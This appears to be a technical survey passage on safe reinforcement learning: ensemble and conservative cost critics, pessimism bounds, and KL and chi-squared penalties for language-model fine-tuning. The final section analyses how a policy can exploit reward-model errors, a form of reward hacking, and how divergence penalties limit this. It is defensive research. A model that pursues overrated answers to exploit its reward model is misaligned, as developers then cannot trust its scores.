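Off-policy algorithms suffer more from this bias. They reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy, which saves a lot of robot time, but the critic must then predict the costs the current policy would incur in situations that older versions met. Wu and colleagues measured this in SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. During training they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged its discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's prediction. On two simulated robot tasks the prediction was far too low, and the policy did poorly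 at keeping within its cost limit. They also trained rival off-policy algorithms more on the same experience, with up to 20 updates per step, which improved reward but not constraint satisfaction.

### Mean plus a multiple of the disagreement

Wu and colleagues replaced the single estimate with the upper bound $\mu + k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of several critics' estimates for the same action. The critics share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in their initial weights. Both the policy update and the multiplier update use the bound, so the multiplier keeps rising until the bound is under the limit.

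The example in the table uses a limit of 25 and five critics. The algorithm applies the limit to an average over states and actions, but for simplicity, in the table it applies to each action separately, as it would with a shield that blocks individual actions.

| Action | Estimates from five critics | Mean | Mean + 0.5σ | Mean + 2σ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 21, 19, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 21 |
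| B | 10, 10, 11, 9, 30 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30 |
| C | 12, 12, 13, 11, 12 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13 |

Action A passes every rule. Action B passes on the mean, but one critic's estimate is well over the limit, and B fails on both the maximum and the mean plus two standard deviations. A policy trained on the mean would prefer B to A, and the bound is meant for such cases.

Action C passes every rule by the widest margin, but its true cost is 40. All five critics make the same error, so they disagree as little about C as they do about A. Rejecting C would require a $k$ above 20, but A would already fail at a $k$ of about 8. The bound makes matters worse in one respect, because a policy that avoids B because of its high bound may well choose C instead.

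B fails only if $k$ exceeds about 1.4. With five critics, $k = 2$ is always at least as strict as the maximum, because no score among $m$ can lie more than $\sqrt{m-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, and this limit is 2 when $m = 5$. In a larger ensemble, a single high estimate has less effect on the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. If 19 critics estimate 10 and one estimates 30, the mean plus two standard deviations is 19.7, which passes, while the maximum is still 30.

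With $k = 2$, Wu and colleagues found that the bound did lie above the measured cost for most of training. Their full algorithm, CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), mostly uses $k = 0.5$, with four critics for walking and running robots and six for navigation. At that setting B would pass, at 18.0. CAL can afford a small $k$ because it also reacts faster to violations. In place of $\lambda$, its policy update uses

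$$\tilde\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - c\,(d - \bar Q_C^{\text{upper}})\bigr),$$

where $\bar Q_C^{\text{upper}}$ is the average of the bound and $c$ is usually 10. When the bound is one unit over the limit, the weight on cost goes up by 10 at once, without waiting for the multiplier's running sum to catch up. One unit under the limit takes 10 off. The policy oscillates less and collects more of its data near the limit, so the critics' disagreement there shrinks and the bound comes down towards the true cost.

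Removing the disagreement term ($k = 0$) led to many more violations, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within its limit, which is the most direct evidence that the term matters. Increasing $k$ generally lowered cost further, but setting it too high limited reward. Adding critics also tended to lower cost, but the effect was noticeable only on the harder of the tasks tested.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The constraint required a target return on each advertiser's spending. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, against 19.5% to 23.1% for four other algorithms, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. A 17.3% violation rate is still a weak guarantee. The trial also didn't test CAL without the disagreement term,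 so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the ensemble.

### Caution and exploration

A policy that avoids actions whose cost is uncertain doesn't collect the data needed to determine their cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path to the goal usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard is present, so it averages 4.7. The long path always costs 4. The short path meets the limit on average, but the paper aims for a policy that also meets it in the worst 5% of episodes, so the long path is the correct choice.

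Their baseline, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), predicts the whole distribution of future cost and keeps the average of the worst outcomes under the limit. This accounts for risk from chance events, such as the guard's presence, which more data can't remove, whereas disagreement among critics reflects a lack of knowledge that more data can remove. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs, but in only 30% when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. In some runs the robot ended up taking neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

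ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) keeps WCSAC's cautious objective for the policy it is training, but reverses the sign of the disagreement when choosing which actions to try, using a lower bound on cost, $\mu - \beta\sigma$, and an upper bound on reward. With $\beta = 1$, action B in the table would have an estimated cost of 6, so the robot would be more likely to try it and learn its real cost. ORAC found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs.

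The gain in safety on harder tasks is less clear. In a navigation task with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC's result was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9. When the limit applied to the worst quarter, both exceeded it, ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. The standard deviations across runs were between about 3 and 5. ORAC also does not enforce the limit during training.

McCarthy and colleagues also varied the number of cost critics on this task. Each policy was trained to limit the average cost of either its worst half or its worst quarter of episodes to 10, and the table gives that average.

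| Cost critics | WCSAC, worst half | ORAC, worst half | WCSAC, worst quarter | ORAC, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

Results do not improve steadily with more critics, but most of these averages come from four runs, so noise could be hiding a steady gain. ORAC also uses disagreement only to pick actions to try, so the figures are little help in judging how many critics an upper bound like CAL's needs.

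*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which limits how far a policy explores. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the average cost estimate for the policy's usual action is 24, and the planned exploratory change would add 4. COX-Q makes only a quarter of the change. If the estimate is already over the limit, COX-Q looks for a change that should improve reward without raising cost, and makes no change if the average estimate would still rise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the cost estimates are accurate.

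They use truncated quantile critics to improve the estimates. Each of five critics predicts a range of possible future costs, and the algorithm pools the predictions, discards the lowest and averages the rest. If the pool were 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 25 and 50, the average would be 12, and dropping the two lowest would raise it to 15. The estimate goes up even where the critics agree, but the size of the increase depends on the range of predicted costs and may be unrelated to the size of the error.

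Li and colleagues discard low cost predictions only in tasks with a speed limit, where costs are frequent. In navigation tasks, where the robot rarely incurs a cost, discarding predictions could slow learning, so they use the average of the worst predicted outcomes instead. The critics still understated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded their cost limits. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the method of exploration. Wu and colleagues had also found that, on one navigation task with rare costs, their upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. A plausible reason is that until the robot has hit enough obstacles, every critic predicts a cost near zero. The predictions then barely differ, as with action C, so $k\sigma$ adds almost nothing.

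The same paper compares COX-Q with CAL in simulated driving. In 2,000 test drives per scenario, COX-Q had 12 collisions at an intersection without traffic lights and CAL had 23. At a T-junction the counts were 21 and 36, and in overtaking they were 99 and 186. But CAL had fewer collisions and off-road incidents during training in all three scenarios. Each algorithm had only one training run. CAL made one update per step of experience instead of the 20 its designers mostly used, because the higher rate made it too conservative with these costs.

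Both algorithms exceeded the cost limit. Each collision adds 10 to the cost, so 99 collisions in 2,000 drives average about 0.5 per drive, against a limit of 0.01. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit that low so that the policy would stay above it and training would keep reducing the cost.

### Ensembles that predict the next state

Another option is to learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model is trained on the states the robot actually reached, so it doesn't learn from its own predictions. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used four or five such networks for simulated robots, each trained on 80% of the data, and a separate classifier to predict whether a state violated a constraint.

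The robot plans eight steps ahead. The planner samples 500 action sequences and simulates each one with every network. At each step it uses the highest cost that any network predicts, so it treats a sequence as unsafe if one network in five predicts contact with a hazard, even though the average predicted cost is only 0.2. The planner keeps up to 12 of the safe sequences with the highest reward, samples new sequences near them and repeats the process. If no sequence is safe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest predicted cost. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

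In the first 10,000 steps of training, a robot using this planner broke constraints 16 times on an easy navigation task and 231 times on a harder one. A planner that subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward broke them 184 and 746 times on the same tasks. Both planners used the same networks and simulations, so the improvement came from filtering out unsafe action sequences before ranking the rest. The experiment didn't include a version with a single network, so we can't tell from it what the ensemble contributed.

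The five simulations can also share an error, because all the networks pass their predictions to the same classifier. If the classifier labels a hazard as open floor, every simulated route across the hazard looks safe, and taking the worst of the five makes no difference.

### Whether the critics are independent enough

Adding $k\sigma$ helps only if $\sigma$ reflects how wrong the critics might be. In many algorithms, the critics learn from the same pessimistic target. For a reward critic, this target might be the observed reward plus the lowest of the critics' predictions for the next step. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) prove in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a target can turn pessimism into optimism. They studied reward in offline training, where pessimism means subtracting the standard deviation, but the same algebra applies to cost with the signs reversed.

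The important difference between separate and shared targets is when the algorithm measures disagreement between critics. With separate targets, each critic carries its own errors back to earlier states, and the algorithm measures disagreement at the end. With a shared target, it measures disagreement at each step and carries the resulting penalty back. Carrying errors or penalties back means taking a weighted sum over related states, and some weights can be negative because of how a network generalises from one state to another.

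Suppose an estimate depends on the values at two states with weights 1 and −0.5, and the critics' standard deviations there are 1 and 3. With a shared target, the penalty is $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward estimate, which rewards the policy for uncertainty. With separate targets and independent errors, the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + (0.5 \times 3)^2} \approx 1.8$, which can't be negative because it is a standard deviation. A cost critic adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, so a shared target could put the intended upper bound below the unpenalized estimate.

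The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, though the same formulas hold for linear models. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics and removed those in which the estimates might diverge. In 221 of the remaining problems, the shared target produced a bonus for at least one action.

The effect was also large in practice. In one set of offline tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze using only a log of undirected runs, with a reward only at the goal. Shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics. Separate targets, a two-line change to the code, let 64 critics score 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the largest maze, where the best earlier method had scored 39.6 and 47.5. Adding critics that share a target can even make an ensemble less reliable. On easier walking and running tasks, four critics that shared the lowest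 prediction did as well as four with separate targets, but increasing the number to 64 made the shared version much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

CAL's cost critics each have their own target, so this flaw doesn't affect its upper bound. COX-Q pools its critics' predictions during learning, and Li and colleagues suspect that this makes the predictions too similar on unfamiliar actions, where disagreement is supposed to serve as a warning. The theorem doesn't cover truncated quantiles, so it is unknown whether COX-Q's estimates could become optimistic in the same way.

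Separate targets may not be enough if the critics share most of a network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three kinds of ensemble that need less compute, including one network with many heads, and all three failed in the mazes under most settings. Three heads were enough for Ahmed and colleagues' reward model, but a reward model, unlike a critic, isn't trained on its own predictions. Keeping the networks fully separate slows training, and 64 of them trained at about a ninth of the speed of one.

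Even fully separate critics learn from the same log. When a log contained only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that disagreement between critics could be too weak a safeguard on its own. They attribute this to the lack of examples of worse actions. They added a term to the training loss that lowers the estimated value of the policy's own actions and raises that of the logged ones. Conservative safety critics similarly raise the estimated cost of the policy's actions and lower that of the logged ones, a method that does not depend on critics disagreeing.

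## Why train critics to overstate cost

An ensemble offers no protection when all its critics understate the same cost. A conservative objective needs only one critic, trained with a loss that makes it overstate the cost of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. This method doesn't require an estimate of the critic's uncertainty, because the loss only compares the policy's current actions with the recorded ones.

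### A penalty for leaving the data

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method for reward. An ordinary critic minimises the squared gap between its estimate and its target. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds two terms to this loss. One lowers the estimated reward of actions the policy would take, and the other raises that of actions in the data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed both signs to get a cautious estimate of cost. With $T$ for the target, $\pi$ for the policy's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the frequencies in the data, the loss at one state is

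$$\alpha \sum_a \bigl(\pi_{\text{data}}(a) - \pi(a)\bigr)\,Q_C(a) \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\bigl(Q_C(a) - T(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action, we can minimise this exactly. Setting the derivative with respect to one entry to zero gives

$$\alpha\bigl(\pi_{\text{data}}(a) - \pi(a)\bigr) + \pi_{\text{data}}(a)\bigl(Q_C(a) - T(a)\bigr) = 0,$$

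and therefore

$$Q_C(a) = T(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right).$$

Each update raises the estimated cost of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data and lowers the estimated cost of the others. Suppose there are two actions and $\alpha = 2$. The last column shows what happens if the loss raises the estimated cost of the policy's actions without lowering that of the recorded ones.

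| | Policy | Data | Change in cost | Change without the lowering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare action | 0.6 | 0.1 | +10.00 | +12.00 |
| Common action | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.11 | +0.89 |
| Average under the policy | | | +5.56 | +7.56 |
| Average under the data | | | 0.00 | +2.00 |

The average change in estimated cost under the policy equals $\alpha \sum_a (\pi - \pi_{\text{data}})^2/\pi_{\text{data}}$, which is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from the data. The loss therefore adds caution without an uncertainty estimate. This works even when an ensemble's members would agree on a wrong answer, as long as the action is rare in the data and the policy favours it.

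However, only the average is overstated. If the common action has a true cost of 26 and the limit is 25, the update lowers its estimate to 24.89, and a check on individual actions would allow it. Kumar and colleagues accept a bound on only the average for reward because training mostly uses the policy's average value, and a bound on every action would be more pessimistic than necessary. Dropping the lowering term restores a bound on each action, but adds another $\alpha$ to every estimate, including those for familiar and well-measured actions.

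The changes also accumulate, because each update feeds into the targets for earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same mismatch at every state, an average change of 5.56 per step adds up to 556. To overstate the total by about 5, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.018. Accumulated pessimism is also a known problem for reward. Kim and Oh reduce it in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by using targets that span several recorded steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. They report better results than single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks. Using these targets for cost could be risky. If careful drivers produced the data, moving a new policy's estimated cost towards theirs would probably make it too low.

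The penalty also doesn't depend on how much data there is. An action that makes up 10% of ten visits to a state gets the same increase as one that makes up 10% of a million visits, though the second estimate is far more reliable. Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound holds with high probability if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required value falls as the dataset grows. If the policy matches the data exactly, the average change is zero and no value of $\alpha$ helps. Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore still has to judge how wrong the estimates might be.

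The penalty applies to unusual actions in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note that a trained policy may also reach states that aren't in the data, where the critic has had no training.

### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used the reversed loss to reduce failures in robots that learn by trial and error, specifically during training, when the policy is at its worst. The critic learns to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure from a signal that shows only whether one has occurred. The robot needs some failures to learn from, so the method can't prevent them all.

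The critic's estimates affect both training and behaviour. In training, a Lagrange multiplier weighs them against reward, and a limit on KL divergence keeps each new policy close to the last. When the robot acts, it samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk does not exceed a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the failure limit and the recent failure rate, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. Once the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative, so no valid probability can meet it.

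This filter checks actions one at a time, but the loss makes the critic overstate cost only on average. In the two-action example, if both actions had the same target, the filter would always choose the common action, because the loss had lowered its estimate. The robot's behaviour could then be riskier than the critic predicts, even though the critic overstates the risk of the unfiltered policy.

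The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze without getting trapped. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another. A four-legged robot, which started with a controller that could already stand, had to walk without falling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the failure limit at 3% per episode and used four random seeds. They compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm, a second algorithm that subtracted 10 from the reward for each failure, constrained policy optimization (CPO, an established algorithm for constrained tasks), and a safety critic that used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty.

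The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the ensemble also reached almost zero failures eventually, but much later. Lower limits on the failure rate reduced failures further but slowed improvement in reward. Even with a limit of zero there were quite a few failures, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Failure rates generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

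Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability $J_C$ of each new policy. With high probability,

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $d$ is the limit, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overstates the change in risk, and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence allowed in one update. The last quantity, $\epsilon_C$, measures how much the new policy could change the risk in the worst state. To keep the failure probability under the limit, $\Delta$ must be large enough to cancel the last term and the sampling error.

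This condition is demanding because nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so the proof uses its worst possible value, 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a common choice for this kind of algorithm, the last term is about 2,800, and $\Delta$ would have to be at least 28. The algorithm caps its risk estimates at 1, so it can't overstate risk by 28. To bring the required $\Delta$ down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.000013, even without sampling error. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also concede that the guarantee fails early in training, and that a very large $\alpha$ would leave the robot with no acceptable action.

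### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

CQL's penalty depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than the action appears in the data, so it can penalise actions that the data cover well. If an action makes up 30% of a large dataset and the new policy takes it 90% of the time, the reversed loss with $\alpha = 2$ adds 4 to its estimated cost, even though the dataset has ample evidence of its true cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) object to simply reversing CQL for this reason in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

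They also object to the other obvious method, which limits both the cost and the policy's distance from the data. Suppose half the data come from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. A policy that stays close to all the data will copy some unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe half solves this, but it also removes the high-reward steps, many of which may be harmless and useful in a safe policy.

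Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) raises the estimated cost only of actions that appear to be outside the training data. To identify them, Xu and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses each action, given the state, into a short code and then reconstructs it. Familiar actions get codes close to a standard normal distribution. If an action's code is too far from that distribution, CPQ pushes the action's estimated cost toward 1.5 times the limit.

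The higher estimates can spread to similar actions in the data. In early experiments, a Lagrange multiplier worked poorly with this distorted critic, so CPQ uses the cost estimate only as a pass-or-fail test. If an action's estimated cost exceeds the limit, CPQ counts its future reward as zero when training the reward critic and updating the policy. Zero is cautious because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until a delivery is complete, zero would be the best available value, and the policy would learn to prefer the forbidden actions.

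Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, using equal amounts of data from a safe and an unsafe policy. CPQ earned more reward than adaptations of earlier offline methods while staying within the limit. One of those methods had separate multipliers for safety and for distance from the data, which increased in turn until they weakened the effect of reward. CPQ sometimes stayed further below the limit than necessary because its autoencoder classified familiar actions as unfamiliar. The opposite error would be more dangerous, since CPQ would not increase the cost of an unfamiliar action classified as familiar.

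CPQ's safety proof has a similar gap. It shows that the policy's *estimated* cost ends up under the limit, and it assumes the critic's only error is the deliberate increase. It therefore doesn't cover sampling error, which can make the critic underestimate the cost of a familiar action.

Researchers are still working on the conflict between reward, safety and closeness to the data. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by training a model to predict recorded sequences of actions, and uses learned reward and cost critics to add a penalty that favours high reward and few violations.

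*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a related method that needs no cost data. It assumes that an expert has shown how to do a task safely but nobody can state the constraints. Earlier work scored a whole run by multiplying the probabilities that its steps resemble the demonstrations. This is very strict, because a run of 100 steps that each have a probability of 0.99 scores only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead judge each step separately. When the policy reaches an unfamiliar state, they find the closest demonstrated state and penalise the critic if it assigns the unfamiliar state a higher value. If the demonstrated state leads to a value of 8, an estimate of 11 adds $3^2 = 9$ to the loss, while an estimate of 6 adds nothing. The policy can then learn to return to familiar states, though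 the method can't distinguish a dangerous state from one that the expert had no reason to visit.

### Adding cost near remembered dangers

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues raise costs where the policy has previously been unsafe. They first measured underestimation in two existing algorithms, CPO and the improved multiplier rule of Stooke and colleagues. For various states, they compared the critic's estimate with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost during training.

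Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and adds a cost that depends on the distances $l_i$:

$$c_{\text{added}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001.$$

If all ten stored states match the current one, the added cost is 3.16. If they are all 0.1 away it is 0.95, and if they are all 1 away it is 0.10. MICE then normalises this and multiplies it by a weight, $\beta$, before adding it to the observed cost. $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs measured in recent runs and falls when they are above, so the method also corrects excessive caution.

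Gao, Ding and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running with a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds. In the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, it greatly reduced violations while earning reward similar to or higher than the other algorithms did. The error in its cost estimates there shrank towards zero.

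The most informative experiment replaced the remembered costs with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate therefore doesn't reliably make a policy safer. A plausible reason is that a constant gives the policy no information about which states are dangerous.

The extra caution is also temporary. The rule for $\beta$ includes a factor of $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of updates, so that the estimates converge to the true cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 0.007 after 500 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000. As the rule is written, an underestimate that appears late in training would get almost no correction.

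MICE can't protect against a danger that the policy has never encountered. Its memory comes from the previous policy, so a hazard might also drop out of the memory once the policy has learned to avoid it. The experiments use exact costs from a simulator, and Gao, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy. For settings such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, they suggest building the memory from existing data.

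### What the data must cover

All these methods depend on the data containing something better than a policy can get by simply avoiding the unfamiliar. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, make this precise for reward. Suppose that for every state and action we know a number $\Gamma(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the error in the critic's one-step target. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts $\Gamma$ from each target and then chooses the actions with the highest estimates. If $\hat\pi$ is the resulting policy and $\pi'$ is any policy we want to compare it with, then

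$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\bigl[\Gamma(s_h, a_h)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over the steps $h$ of an episode.

Because the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma$, the estimates are never too high, so $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much as its estimate. Since $\hat\pi$ takes the actions with the highest estimates, its estimate is at least as high as the one for following $\pi'$. Each step along the path of $\pi'$ can make that estimate too low by at most $2\Gamma$, because the target may already be too low by $\Gamma$ and the algorithm then subtracts $\Gamma$ again.

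The bound includes only uncertainty along the path of $\pi'$. This is an advantage of pessimism, because the data need not cover every possible action, but they must cover every step of a good policy. Suppose $\Gamma = c/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ examples, and a good policy takes ten steps. With 10,000 examples of each step, $\hat\pi$ loses at most $0.2c$ compared with that policy. If one step has only a single example, the bound rises to $2.18c$, and collecting 100 times as much data on the other nine lowers it only to $2.02c$.

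The theorem also requires $\Gamma$ to bound the error, and CQL's loss was designed to avoid this kind of uncertainty estimate. CQL's penalty may be larger or smaller than the actual error for a given action, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to CQL. CPQ's bound on lost reward also depends on coverage, and it weakens as the rarest relevant state in the data becomes rarer.

For cost, the algorithm adds $\Gamma$ instead of subtracting it. If $\Gamma$ is valid, a policy's true cost is at most this raised estimate, so any policy whose raised estimate is within the limit satisfies the constraint. Such a policy is hard to find when the data have poor coverage. Suppose every driver in the data speeds through a junction. Braking early may be safe, but the data contain no examples of it, so its upper bound is very high. The algorithm must then reject both speeding, which is costly in the data,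 and braking.

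## Why keep a language model near its reference model

Conservative critics penalise actions that are rare in the data. Developers of language models usually take a simpler precaution, the KL penalty for departing from the reference model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

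The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation is the same as for the opponent who chose a pessimistic reward distribution, with the sign reversed. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

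Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 99.9% of the time and an odd one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores the odd one 1 point higher. The best policy gives the odd answer 0.3% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 13% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. Only differences between scores matter, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The argument for the penalty is that a reward model makes smaller errors on answers like those it learned from, and the reference model mostly writes such answers. The method needs only a frozen copy of the starting model to supply the old probabilities, not a second reward model or an estimate of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues found that it can work without an ensemble, but with a considerable loss of quality.

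Under favourable assumptions, the penalty also limits how much a policy can gain from errors. If the errors on the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at divergence $D$ can raise its average error by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. At 0.08 nats, that limit is $0.4\sigma$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for light-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. They show that a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

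### A stronger penalty for rare answers

The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a rare answer 10,000 times as likely adds only 9.2 nats for each time the policy gives it. The error in the reward model can grow much faster than that. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its average squared error on the reference model's answers. For a new policy, the average size of the error satisfies

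$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[|\text{error}|\bigr] \le \sqrt{C^\pi \varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ equals 1 when the policy matches the reference model and grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.1 for the reference model but could reach 1 for a policy with a coefficient of 100.

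Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which with their scaling is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(C^\pi - 1).$$

This penalizes the policy directly for losing coverage. The method also keeps a KL term, mainly because it makes the algebra work. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the combined penalty limits any answer's probability to roughly $1 + R/\beta$ times its probability under the reference model, while the KL penalty alone allows up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

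Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives a worthless answer 40% of the time and two rare answers 5% of the time each. One rare answer has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. A set of ten comparisons may contain neither rare answer, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policies are as follows.

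| | Reference model | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Overrated rare answer | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The KL penalty would also work here with a larger $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy gives the safe answer 62% of the time and the overrated one 17%. But a large $\beta$ limits the policy's improvement even where the reward model is right, so developers want to reduce it as they collect more data. In the general version of the example, with $n$ comparisons and a probability of $1/(2n)$ for each rare answer, the KL weight has to stay above about $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.22 for ten comparisons and still 0.036 for a million. With the combined penalty, the weight can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

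The resulting guarantee, like the one Jin and colleagues proved for pessimism, requires the data to cover only the policy chosen for comparison. However, the constant in the bound includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. The guarantee also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer an equivalent guarantee for preferences in general, including cyclical ones.

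Huang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, then puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it can train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The modified algorithm, χPO, adds the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the logarithm. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

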